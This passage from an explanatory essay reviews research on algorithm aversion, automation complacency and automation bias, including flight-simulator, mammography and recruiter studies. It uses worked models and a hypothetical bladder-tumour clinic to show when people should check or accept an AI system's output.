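People showed no preference between AI and a non-expert, and almost none when the AI had limited autonomy. This helps explain the 2019 results, where the algorithm only gave advice and the human adviser was an ordinary participant. These comparisons are between studies that may also have differed in other ways, so they are weaker evidence than an experiment that varies one feature at a time.

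Most of the 440 results provide little evidence about algorithm aversion in the strict sense. Only 35 concern an AI that performed better than the human, and their average is close enough to zero that chance could explain the difference. Another 275 come from studies that gave no information about whether the AI or the human performed better.

The person's own role also matters. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI and What Policymakers Should Know* describes a meta-analysis that separated people deciding whether to follow advice from bystanders who only evaluated it. The decision-makers strongly preferred human advice, while the bystanders thought AI advice was just as good. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) combined 287 results from more than 119,000 people and found that acceptance also depends on the AI's role, capability and range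 of expertise.

In the bladder clinic, a patient choosing between diagnosis by software and diagnosis by a urologist is comparing a machine with an expert, and the machine would make the final decision. On these figures, the patient is likely to prefer the urologist. A urologist who sees the software's outlines on her screen still makes the final decision, which should make her more receptive, but she is comparing the software with herself. A medical student might welcome the same outlines. The three could react differently even if they agreed on how accurate the software is.

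### Capability and the need for personal treatment

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, tried to explain the whole pattern with two conditions. Their theory predicts that people will prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than humans at the task and do not think the task requires attention to what is unique about a person.

They tested this on 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. Coders rated each kind of decision on both questions. People preferred AI where it seemed more capable and personal treatment seemed unnecessary (d = 0.27). In all other cases they preferred humans (d = −0.50). According to MIT Sloan, where one of the researchers works, people prefer AI for forecasting a product's sales or dating a painting, but often prefer a doctor for diagnosing skin cancer, even when the AI is more accurate.

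*AI Aversion or Appreciation?* argues that seeming more capable is not enough to make people prefer AI. Its supplement gives separate results for tasks where AI seemed more capable but personal treatment seemed necessary. After the researchers removed outliers, these results averaged −0.43, which supports the theory, although the average is based on only 27 results. The coders also rated how analytical and how emotional each decision was, but these ratings did not identify the tasks where people preferred AI.

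The same supplement makes it possible to estimate an overall average. Weighting each of the four combinations of answers by its number of results gives

(106 × 0.27 − 27 × 0.43 − 181 × 0.36 − 92 × 0.47) / 406 = −0.23

This is close to the −0.21 in the other meta-analysis. Both figures depend on which tasks researchers chose to study, so neither measures how people feel about algorithms in general. If more researchers had studied sales forecasts and fewer had studied medical decisions, the average would have been higher.

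The theory is also only a rough guide to any single case. For tasks that meet both conditions, the researchers expect the true effect to fall between −0.14 and 0.67 in 80 per cent of new studies, so some would show mild aversion. The two meta-analyses also disagree about robots. Qin and his co-authors found more appreciation for physical robots than for algorithms, while *Not all AI is created equal* found more aversion to robots than to any other kind of AI (−0.83), though from only 13 results.

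### Evidence on language models

Both meta-analyses are mostly about older technology. Qin and his co-authors included articles up to 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the other meta-analysis included articles up to 2023. Aversion was already shrinking by then. In *Not all AI is created equal*, the average was −0.42 for 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 from 2020 onwards. In the later period, people judged AI to be about as competent as humans (0.02), but their feelings about it (−0.17) and behaviour towards it (−0.19) were still slightly less favourable.

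*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) offers more direct evidence about language models. In this experiment, 400 South Korean employees aged 35 to 55 divided a hypothetical pension balance among eleven investment products. All belonged to workplace pension schemes in which employees choose their own investments. They then saw a portfolio recommended by an AI system and could revise their own.

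Half of them saw an aggressive portfolio from GPT-4 Turbo, with 30 per cent in one very risky product. The other half saw a cautious one from GPT-4o, with 40 per cent in the two safest products. The researchers then measured where each final portfolio lay between the two recommendations:

position = (A − C) · (p − C) / |A − C|²

Here A, C and p are the lists of eleven percentages in the aggressive, cautious and chosen portfolios. The dot means multiplying the matching entries of two lists and adding the results, and |A − C|² is the list A − C multiplied by itself in this way. The cautious portfolio has a position of 0, the aggressive one 1, and a portfolio halfway between them 0.5. The two groups would have ended at about the same average position if everyone had ignored the advice, and 1 apart if everyone had copied it.

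They ended 0.37 apart, after an adjustment for where they started. Most participants (81 per cent) changed their portfolio. Of those who did, 95 per cent moved towards the advice, going about halfway. These figures roughly account for the 0.37 gap, since 0.81 × 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.38.

People seem to treat a language model much as they treat a human adviser. Logg and her co-authors report that people typically move 30 to 35 per cent of the way towards another person's advice. However, the pension experiment's measure is not identical to this one, and nobody in the experiment received advice from a human, so it cannot show whether people preferred a human adviser or a language model.

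It also cannot show whether participants followed the advice too little or too much, because neither portfolio was the right answer. The aggressive one had an expected return 3.1 percentage points higher and volatility 6.3 points higher. There was some sign of overconfidence. Afterwards, 27 per cent of participants said that their original portfolio had offered a higher return than the AI's at a lower risk, but this was true of about 3 per cent. Those who mistakenly believed this changed their portfolios as much as others did, but less of the change was towards the AI's portfolio.

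The researchers ran the experiment in spring 2024, and much better models have since replaced the two they used. People may follow current models more closely because the advice is better, or because they are used to asking for it. Asking people whose advice they prefer is a poor way to find out. *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2023) found that people said they preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics, but these preferences did not predict whether or how they used the advice.

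On balance, the evidence does not suggest that people generally distrust algorithms. They are wary of AI that replaces an expert or makes decisions about them personally, and this wariness seems to be declining. They give too little weight to good advice from any source, including algorithms. Some users make the opposite mistake. In *The Role of Heuristics and Biases During Complex Choices* (Gurney, Miller and Pynadath, 2023), 400 people searched for the best setting of two dials, and an AI helper controlled one dial in the later rounds. Some participants relied on the helper too much and got worse results, particularly when the researchers described the task as avoiding losses.

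### From the laboratory to the workplace

Most of these experiments differ from real work in ways that could exaggerate either mistake. Irlenbusch recommends treating them as evidence about what raises or lowers reliance on AI, not as estimates of how much people rely on it everywhere. *Not all AI is created equal* argues that resistance to AI often results from how researchers study it, and that the effects are smaller in more realistic studies. Its results tables give this claim only weak support. Average aversion was slightly smaller where participants had real incentives (−0.16, compared with −0.22) but slightly larger in field studies (−0.25, compared with −0.21), and chance could explain both differences. Only 21 of the 440 results came from the field.

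A short experiment can exaggerate appreciation or aversion, depending on what participants see. Those who guessed a man's weight encountered the algorithm once and never learned of a mistake, so they probably relied on it more than they would have after a month of using it. In the 2015 experiment, students who had seen the model's errors made one choice for a whole round. At work they could have gone back to the model after a run of bad forecasts of their own, so the experiment may overstate how long aversion lasts. Neither design gives people time to become complacent, so both would underestimate how often people fail to check an algorithm after four hundred uneventful examinations.

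Online participants usually know little about the task, which makes them more willing than professionals to accept advice. If the security professionals are typical, results from online participants exaggerate how much experts will rely on an algorithm. Participants' lack of knowledge also makes aversion look more harmful than it is, because they rarely have information that the model lacks.

Low pay can exaggerate both over-reliance on AI and aversion to it. Gurney and his co-authors paid participants $2 for about 15 minutes, plus a bonus of up to $2. Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, reviewed 97 studies of AI-assisted decisions by online workers and found that only 47 mentioned both a basic payment and a bonus. They warn that money may motivate participants more than the imagined stakes of the decision do. Participants who want to finish quickly will do whatever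 takes the least effort, so low pay will exaggerate over-reliance when they can accept the AI's answer with one click, and aversion when they have already worked out an answer and changing it takes more thought.

Participants also have no patients or clients and no professional liability. They may therefore check answers less carefully than a doctor would, in which case the experiment will exaggerate complacency. But they also don't face the extra blame that professionals can receive for following an algorithm, so the experiment may understate how often doctors reject good advice. In a hospital that disciplines doctors for overruling the software, doctors would have more reason than participants to accept its answers, and the experiment would understate over-reliance.

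## Why do people stop checking systems that are usually right?

Complacency takes time to develop, so much of what researchers know about it comes from people who supervise the same equipment for long periods, such as plant operators and pilots. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why this job is harder than it looks in industrial plants where a computer runs the process and an operator takes over when something goes wrong. By late 2016, about 1,800 scholarly works had cited the paper.

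Bainbridge pointed out that designers who automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable still leave the operator every task they cannot work out how to automate. The operator also has to monitor the automation, even though the company installed it because it does the job better than the operator can. Bainbridge's argument covers four difficulties with this arrangement, which later writers have called the problems of capacity, attention, attitude and currency.

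The capacity problem is that a person may be unable to judge the machine's work. A computer can weigh more factors than an operator, faster and by more exact criteria, so she cannot verify each step as it happens. In high-frequency trading, for example, faulty software can make many more trades before anyone diagnoses the fault. The operator can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. But if the company automated the decision because human judgement was not good enough, her judgement is also a poor check on the result.

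This problem is less severe where an answer is easier to check than to produce. A urologist may overlook a small tumour on her own but recognise it once the software has outlined it. If the software outlines nothing, though, she has to search the whole bladder wall again to check that it hasn't missed a tumour.

People can stop paying attention to a system even when they are able to judge its output. Bainbridge cited Mackworth's 1950 experiments as evidence that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can replace the constant watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. A traditional remedy is to make operators log the readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it, so the readings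 look normal until the fault is too large to control.

Operators who see a system work day after day come to assume that it will keep working. Bainbridge wrote little about this, and her one anecdote about operators' attitudes describes resistance to automation instead. When no manager was there at night, the operators at one automated plant turned off the automation and ran the process by hand. She connected this with skill, since operators who never control the process lose the ability to take over and some of their standing at work. A dull supervisory job can therefore lead operators to resist the automation as well as to slack off.

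Currency means keeping skills in practice. An experienced operator changes a plant's output smoothly with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. After a long period of watching the automation, the experienced operator may perform like the inexperienced one, and she will have to take over just when the process is behaving strangely. She will also lack a feel for what the plant is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this feel, but an emergency rarely allows that long. Loss of practice may also discourage checking, because a person who doubts she could fix a fault has less reason to look for one.

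### Complacency in a flight simulator

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested when people stop noticing an automated system's failures. Participants did three computer tasks at once: keeping a moving target centred with a joystick, pumping fuel between tanks to keep the levels right, and supervising automation that monitored a set of gauges.

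A year earlier, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues had reported a 24-participant version in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992). In each ten-minute block, the needles on four gauges drifted out of place 16 times in total. Usually the automation detected the fault, turned on a red light and corrected it within four seconds. When the automation failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to spot the needle and press a key.

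For some participants in the 1993 experiment, the automation caught the same number of faults in every block, either 14 or 9 out of 16. For the others, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with constant reliability were much worse at noticing the automation's failures. They detected about 33 per cent of them on average, compared with 82 per cent for people with variable reliability.

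The researchers had told everyone to focus on the joystick and the fuel, so participants who neglected the gauges were partly following instructions. But participants whose automation varied in reliability had the same instructions, noticed most of the failures and did the other two tasks just as well. Participants whose automation had constant reliability could apparently have watched the gauges more closely without doing worse on the joystick and fuel tasks.

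The 1992 report explains the difference with the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it, and that each similar encounter strengthens that view. People have less chance to form a fixed view if the device changes every ten minutes.

For participants whose automation had constant reliability, whether it caught 14 of 16 faults or 9 made no significant difference. This is surprising if people stop checking because a system is usually right, since the less reliable system missed nearly half the faults. With about six people at each level, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The result still suggests that people may stop checking a mediocre system if it behaves consistently.

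In the last 20 minutes the automation stopped working altogether. People who were used to constant reliability then noticed more faults than before, but still fewer than the others did.

### Why competing tasks matter

When the gauges were their only task, participants in the 1993 study detected failures very efficiently, whether reliability was constant or variable. Competing tasks probably matter because people see the effects of neglecting them sooner. A participant who looks away from the moving target sees her error as soon as she looks back. Because the automation has probably dealt with any fault, she usually loses nothing by skipping a glance at the gauges, and so she learns to watch the target.

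Researchers disagree about whether people stop checking because of attention or attitude. Some argue that other tasks only distract people who already believe they can leave the system alone, which would make that belief the real cause. The simulator results suggest that complacency requires both the distraction and the belief. Participants kept checking when they had competing tasks but the system's reliability varied, and when its reliability was constant but they had nothing else to do.

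Bainbridge's half-hour limit applies to displays on which very little happens, such as those at a well-run plant, where an operator may wait months for a fault. The good performance on the single task does not contradict this limit, because a needle drifted about every 40 seconds and each session lasted 30 minutes.

Bailey and Scerbo (2007) came closer to such conditions. Their participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand and watched several displays for a single automation failure over three sessions. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired their monitoring, and it got worse as they gained experience with the system. A single failure is closer to what happens in a real cockpit than failures every few minutes, but it gives only a rough measure of how well any one person monitors.

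Withdrawing attention from an automated task also has benefits. In another experiment in the 1992 report, people did better at the joystick task when a computer took over the gauges or the fuel. Checking everything would remove much of this benefit. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which computer help made overall performance worse, because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to the work.

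### Missed events and false advice

In the simulator, complacent people missed faults that the automation had not reported. People can also follow automated advice that their instruments contradict. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested both kinds of error in a simulated flight task. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), half of the 80 student volunteers had a very reliable but imperfect computer aid, and the other half had only the instruments.

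People with the aid made errors of omission by missing events that it failed to announce. They responded to these events about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for people without an aid. They also made errors of commission by following the aid when it recommended the wrong action. They did this about 65 per cent of the time, although the instruments showed that the action was wrong.

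It is often sensible to rely on an aid's silence. Suppose an event occurs in 10 per cent of intervals, and the aid announces 95 per cent of events and never gives a false alarm. If the aid is silent, the chance that an event has occurred is

(0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90) = 0.0055

or about half of 1 per cent. Someone with no other evidence could reasonably relax. The students had better evidence on their instruments, so their errors are harder to excuse. But these error rates come from the occasions when the aid failed. An aid may prevent more errors on the occasions when it works than it causes when it fails, so they cannot settle whether people are better off with one.

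In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention plays a central role in both. These problems affect experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not overcome complacency. Inattention can explain some errors of commission, because a person may look at the right instrument without taking in the reading, like the operators who wrote down numbers without noticing them.

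Other researchers stress the differences between complacency and automation bias. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* links automation bias to wrong advice and complacency to missing advice. In its experiment, people controlled a simulated process with an aid that worked perfectly for several trials before its first failure. The researchers compared wrong and missing advice at this first failure so that participants would expect neither.

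Inattention cannot explain every case. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, cite earlier work showing that automation bias also occurs when people have only one task. It depends more closely on mental load, and people are more likely to overtrust a system when its answers are hard to verify. The 1992 report offers limited support for this. When a computer took over one of the three tasks, people noticed 50 per cent of its deviations in the joystick task and 40 per cent in the gauge task, but only 25 per cent in the fuel task, the most complex. Removing distractions may therefore do little to help a doctor who accepts wrong advice because the right answer is hard to work out.

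### Leaving the effort to the machine

Another explanation, from social psychology, concerns effort. In 1913 Maximilien Ringelmann had men pull on a rope in groups of different sizes. The larger the group, the further its total pull fell below the sum of what its members could pull alone.

*Collaborating with Virtual Assistants in Organizations* (Stieglitz, Mirbabaie and colleagues, 2021) describes several theories of why people loaf like this. People may feel less responsible when others share the work, or hold back because they expect the group to succeed without their full effort. They may also reduce their effort to match teammates who seem lazy. The last theory hardly applies to software, which does not get lazy, but the first two do. A urologist may feel less responsible for a missed tumour if the software missed it too, and she can reasonably expect the software to find most tumours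 no matter how carefully she looks.

Stieglitz and his co-authors gave 102 online participants a text-based virtual assistant to help with a work task. Participants showed signs of loafing and tended to pass responsibility to the assistant. This supports the comparison with human groups, but it is only indirect evidence about how many of a machine's errors people miss.

Inuwa-Dutse and colleagues tested more directly what happens when the machine errs. Their experiment on criminal justice decisions had 239 participants in eight conditions, some of which were meant to induce loafing through a run of correct decisions by the machine. Some participants saw explanations of the machine's decisions, and in some conditions another person validated the decisions. These measures usually made little difference to accuracy. But when the machine was wrong, people in whom the researchers had induced loafing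 performed poorly, while those who saw only explanations were better at overriding it. The conditions averaged only 30 people each, so the comparisons between them are imprecise.

### Radiologists, recruiters and chatbot users

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 27 radiologists. Each radiologist rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked, and saw a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

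| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience made a clear difference only when the suggestion was wrong, and even the very experienced radiologists then gave the wrong rating more than half the time. The gap between the columns overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because it also includes the help from correct ones. But the experiment shows that automation bias can arise without a long record of success. The radiologists had seen only ten correct suggestions before the system began to make mistakes, and after that it was wrong 30 per cent of the time.

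Experience does not always protect people. Kathleen Mosier, one of Skitka's co-authors, and her colleagues found that experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission. Pilots may differ from radiologists because experience helps a radiologist recognise that a suggested rating is wrong, but does not prompt a pilot to check an instrument when no alarm has sounded.

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested whether people become less careful when they have a better system. In his experiment, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, 181 professional recruiters each assessed 44 job applications, and some had better AI than others. Recruiters with the higher-quality AI spent less time on the applications, followed its recommendations more readily and made less accurate assessments than those with the lower-quality AI. The effect came mainly from experienced recruiters. This is unusually direct evidence that a better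 AI can make a team perform worse, although it comes from a single experiment on one kind of task.

Language models let people hand over the reasoning as well as the answer. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave called this "cognitive surrender" in their 2026 paper *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. Participants could consult a chatbot, and the researchers secretly controlled whether it gave the right answer. In the first experiment, people with the chatbot scored 25 percentage points higher than people without one when it was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it had misled them.

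These people were not necessarily foolish to rely on the chatbot. If it is right in a share p of cases, and people respond to it as they did in the experiment, access to it improves average accuracy when

25p > 15(1 − p)

which means that p must be above 0.375. With a chatbot that is right 90 per cent of the time, average accuracy would rise by 0.9 × 25 − 0.1 × 15 = 21 points. People could still do better by catching some of its mistakes. Current models seldom fail at puzzles like these, so the experiment is better evidence of how people respond to a wrong answer than of how often they will receive one.

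### When a more reliable system leaves more errors uncaught

Some human factors researchers argue that automation is most dangerous when it works consistently most of the time. Yet complacency does little harm if a system almost never fails. These claims are compatible if danger first rises with reliability and then falls, which can happen because the number of missed errors depends on two quantities:

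missed errors per case = error rate × share of errors that go undetected

People may check a more reliable system less and so miss a larger share of its errors. The number of missed errors rises only if that share grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. If the error rate halves, for example, the share has to more than double. That is impossible when people already miss more than half the errors, so in that case halving the error rate always reduces the number missed.

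In the flight simulator, the more reliable automation left fewer errors uncaught. It failed on 2 faults per block, while the less reliable automation failed on 7. If participants whose automation had constant reliability missed two-thirds of its failures at both levels, they missed about 1.3 per block with the more reliable automation and 4.7 with the less reliable. Even if they had never checked the gauges, they would have missed only 2 per block with the more reliable automation.

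Consistent reliability did more harm. Automation that alternated between the two levels failed on 4.5 faults per block on average, but people missed only 18 per cent of those failures, or about 0.8 per block. The variable automation therefore left fewer faults uncaught than the better constant automation, even though it failed more than twice as often. In the 1992 report, the person and the automation together also caught more faults when reliability varied. If people had paid the same attention to the better constant automation, fewer than 0.4 faults per block would have gone uncaught, so these results are not a reason for engineers to build erratic systems.

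A simple model shows how missed errors can rise and then fall. Suppose a person checks an answer only if at least one of the system's last 20 answers was wrong, and otherwise accepts it. Suppose also that her checks catch every error, and that she always finds out later whether an answer was wrong. If each answer has an independent probability r of being right, the chance that the last 20 were all right is r²⁰. The expected number of missed errors per case is then

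(1 − r) × r²⁰

Over 1,000 cases, this gives:

| System's accuracy | Errors | Share undetected | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 1% | 2 |
| 90% | 100 | 12% | 12 |
| 95% | 50 | 36% | 18 |
| 99% | 10 | 82% | 8 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 98% | 1 |

Improving the system from 80 to 95 per cent accuracy increases the number of missed errors about eightfold, because the person's checking falls faster than the system's error rate. Improving it from 95 to 99 per cent cuts missed errors by more than half, because she has already mostly stopped checking and her checking can't fall much further.

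In the model, the most dangerous level of accuracy depends on how many past answers a person looks back over. Someone who looks back over n answers misses the most errors when the accuracy is n / (n + 1), which is about 95 per cent for n = 20 and about 99 per cent for n = 100. The peak is also much lower for n = 100, at fewer than 4 missed errors per 1,000 cases. Real people don't follow such a simple rule, and they often never learn that they accepted a wrong answer. A urologist may not find out about a missed tumour for months, if at all, so she may keep accepting the software's results when the person in the model would have started checking again.

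The share of errors that people miss rises all the way down the table, even after the number they miss begins to fall. Evidence from failures alone is therefore misleading. An accident investigator who looked only at failures would find that people missed 98 per cent of the most accurate system's errors, and might conclude that this system was the most dangerous. Bailey and Scerbo's finding that participants monitored poorly at realistic levels of reliability needs the same caution. It shows that people are less likely to notice a given failure of a highly reliable system, but such a system also fails less often.

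Missed errors also differ in how much harm they do. A very accurate system may fail only in unusual cases, where the person is out of practice and a mistake is especially harmful. In the table, the 99 per cent system would do more harm than the 95 per cent one if its missed errors were, on average, more than about 2.2 times as harmful. Some writers therefore propose giving people in high-stakes work a task of their own instead of having them only watch a machine that is good but not nearly perfect.

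A hospital can use the formula when considering new software for detecting bladder tumours. Suppose its present software misses 8 per cent of tumours and its urologists catch 90 per cent of those, so that 0.8 per cent of all tumours go undetected. If the new software misses 2 per cent, the team would do worse with it only if the urologists missed more than 40 per cent of those. But if the urologists catch only half of the tumours that the present software misses, 4 per cent of all tumours now go undetected, and the new software could not make this worse even if the urologists stopped looking altogether. The hospital therefore needs to measure how often its urologists find tumours that the software has missed, which it cannot learn by testing the software alone.

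## Is algorithmic vigilance a sound target?

A hospital needs a standard for how its urologists should use good software if it wants them neither to dismiss it nor to stop checking it. Zerilli and colleagues proposed algorithmic vigilance as that standard in 2022. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) had already called automation bias and algorithm aversion "opposing phenomena", because automation bias leads people to comply with recommendations too much and algorithm aversion leads them to comply too little. Zerilli and colleagues added a target between the two and asked which features of a system would move people towards it.

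They did not want designers simply to make people trust AI more. Greater trust may help someone who rejects good advice, but it makes someone who already leaves too much to the AI even less careful. Explaining how a model works can also push people in either direction. Too much information can overload them, so that they follow the model when it is wrong, while a confusing explanation can put them off a model that is right. Asking users whether they trust the system more is therefore the wrong way to test a new screen.

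A vigilant user has to know how good the system is compared with herself and keep that knowledge up to date, which is why Zerilli and his co-authors favoured continuous feedback on performance over a single overall figure. She also has to notice signs that the system may be wrong in the case before her, and be willing to act on them. A vigilant urologist would readily accept most of the software's outlines. But if she knew that it did badly on recently treated bladders, she would inspect the walls of those bladders more closely herself.

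### Vigilance and calibrated trust

Human factors researchers already had a similar target. In 2004 Lee and See called trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Trust that exceeds the system's ability leads to misuse, and too little trust leads to disuse. They advised designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust, so the 2022 review was not the first to reject trust as an end in itself.

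Calibration in this sense is not enough. If the software is right on 80 per cent of patches and a urologist believes that it is, her trust is well calibrated, but she still doesn't know which patches it gets wrong. Lee and See therefore also considered resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of ability. If her trust has high resolution, it will fall when the software moves from a task it does well to one it does badly.

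Calibrated trust with high resolution is close to vigilance. The main difference is that trust is an attitude, while vigilance includes where a person looks and how she spends her time. An operator could know exactly when the automation is weak and still be looking at something else when it fails.

The reasons for trust matter too. Lee and See traced trust to a system's performance, the process by which it works, and the purpose its designers had for it. In an experiment by Hussein and colleagues, reported in *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust*, participants relied on a simulated swarm of drones more when their trust came mainly from its reliability, but made more correct rejections when it came from the swarm's transparency. Asking participants how much they trusted the swarm could easily have missed this difference.

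Other experiments measure what people do with advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that scored appropriate reliance this way and found that researchers still disagreed about how to define it.

### Separate scores for right and wrong advice

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, offered a measure that many later researchers have used. It consists of two scores, for experiments in which people answer alone, see the advice and then answer again:

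relative AI reliance = times she switches to the right answer / cases where she was wrong at first and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = times she keeps the right answer / cases where she was right at first and the AI was wrong

Each score runs from 0 to 1, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes 1 on both as the ideal. The two urologists from the earlier example both switched to the software's answer in half of their disagreements with it, but their scores differ. The one who ended with 176 correct answers switched on 18 of the 30 patches where the software was right, which gives a score of 0.6, and kept her own answer on 8 of the 10 where it was wrong, which gives 0.8. Her colleague, who ended with 164, scores 0.4 and 0.2.

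A change to a system can raise relative AI reliance but lower relative self-reliance. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants who saw explanations with examples had higher relative AI reliance than those whose explanations only listed the features behind the AI's answer, but lower relative self-reliance than those who saw no explanation. The examples seem to have made the AI more persuasive whether it was right or wrong.

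A real improvement in overall appropriate reliance can be misleading. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by about 2 to 4 percentage points, but participants overrode 40.0 per cent of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that chance could explain. The paper warns against treating the overall gain as evidence that people had become better at telling right advice from wrong.

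The two scores leave out every case in which the person and the AI agree at first, including those where both are wrong. Both urologists shared 10 wrong answers with the software, and they might have caught some of them by looking more closely. The scores also require an answer from the person before she sees the AI's. Of the 22 experiments reviewed by Raees and Papangelis, 20 collected this answer, but it often goes unrecorded in ordinary work. Software that outlines tumours during an examination, for example, gives the urologist no chance to record what she would have thought without it.

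For such cases, *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) uses a simpler measure, the chance that a person's decision matches the AI's right answers or differs from its wrong ones. With only two options, this equals the person's accuracy. The measure can show whether the team does well, but to find out what its urologists need help with, a hospital would still have to analyze cases with right advice separately from cases with wrong advice.

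### Is vigilance a midpoint?

Suppose an AI system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Ana and Tom each accept 80 of its answers and reverse the other 20. Ana accepts the 80 right answers and scores 100. Tom accepts 80 per cent of the right answers and 80 per cent of the wrong ones, so he keeps 64 right answers and corrects 4 wrong ones. He scores 68, but would have scored 80 by accepting every answer.

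Ana and Tom are at the same point on a scale of how much advice people accept. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example, in which an AI is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time. Their accuracy could be anywhere from 33.3 to 100 per cent. For Ana and Tom, the lowest possible score is 60, which someone would get by reversing 20 right answers and none of the wrong ones.

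Tom may even have well-calibrated trust. Suppose he correctly believes that the system is right 80 per cent of the time, and therefore accepts 80 per cent of its answers. Psychologists call this strategy probability matching, and it is a bad one. Unless he has some clue about which answers are wrong, he should accept them all.

Moving Tom towards the middle would make him worse. If a person cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, and accepts a share r of the answers from a system whose accuracy is a, then

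accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − r)

When a is 0.8, a user with no discernment scores 50 per cent if he accepts half the answers, 68 per cent if he accepts 80 per cent of them, and 80 per cent if he accepts them all. Such a user does best at the loafing end of the spectrum, as long as the system is right more than half the time. Most people have some discernment because they have their own judgement of the case, which can make rejecting some advice worthwhile.

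A single line also cannot represent someone who makes both mistakes. The urologist who ended with 164 correct answers rejected most of the advice that would have corrected her and accepted most of the advice that misled her, so her halfway rate of switching did not indicate balance.

It would be more accurate to put accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice on separate axes, since a person can be good at one and bad at the other. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman made a similar separation between automation and human control. Designers of automated systems had long assumed that more automation must mean less control, as *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* explains, but Shneiderman recommended high levels of both. A digital camera, for example, automates light sensing and image stabilization but leaves the photographer in control of the picture.

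Zerilli and his co-authors could reply that they never meant people should accept a middling share of the system's advice. Courage lies between cowardice and recklessness, but it doesn't consist of running away from half of all dangers. On this reading, the midpoint is a useful reminder that correcting one mistake can cause the opposite one. It becomes harmful if managers take it literally and set a target for how often staff should override the system, because managers can learn very little from that rate about whether staff are rejecting the right advice.

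### How much checking is enough?

A midpoint works better as a target for checking, because people can check too little or too much. The engineering psychologist Neville Moray argued that researchers cannot call an operator complacent until they have worked out how often an ideal operator would have checked. Even an ideal operator with many instruments will miss some faults, because no one can look at them all at once, so a missed fault does not prove complacency.

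This challenged much of the earlier research. According to the *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, Wiener had described complacency as a low level of suspicion. Others used the term to explain why people miss a larger share of failures when automation is more reliable. But a low level of suspicion can be enough. A person should look less often at an instrument that rarely fails, even though she will then miss a larger share of its few failures.

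In the flight simulator, people whose automation varied in reliability caught far more failures than those whose automation did not, without neglecting their other tasks. This comparison is better evidence of complacency than the low detection rate alone, which does not show complacency by Moray's standard.

For a single decision, checking is worthwhile when

error rate × chance of catching the error × loss from the error > cost of checking

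Suppose an uncaught error does 100 units of harm, a check catches 80 per cent of errors, and each check takes time and effort equivalent to 2 units of harm. If the system is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, a check prevents 0.05 × 0.8 × 100 = 4 units of harm on average, so it is worth doing. If the system is wrong in 1 per cent of cases, a check prevents only 0.8 units on average, and the person should accept the answer without checking. The break-even error rate is 2.5 per cent.

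Checking can be worthwhile even when errors are rare, if each error does enough harm. If an error did 1,000 units of harm, checking would prevent an average of 8 units per case even at an error rate of 1 per cent. A missed cancer usually does more harm than a needless biopsy, so a urologist should be quicker to check when the software outlines nothing than when it outlines a harmless patch, provided the two kinds of error are about equally common and equally easy to catch.

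An average error rate can also hide the cases most worth checking. Suppose the software is wrong about 10 of 1,000 patients, and 5 of those errors fall among the 50 patients who have recently had a treatment that inflames the bladder. With the original costs, the options compare as follows:

| Whom the urologist checks | Cost of checking | Harm prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 patients | 2,000 | 800 | −1,200 |
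| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the 50 recently treated patients | 100 | 400 | 300 |

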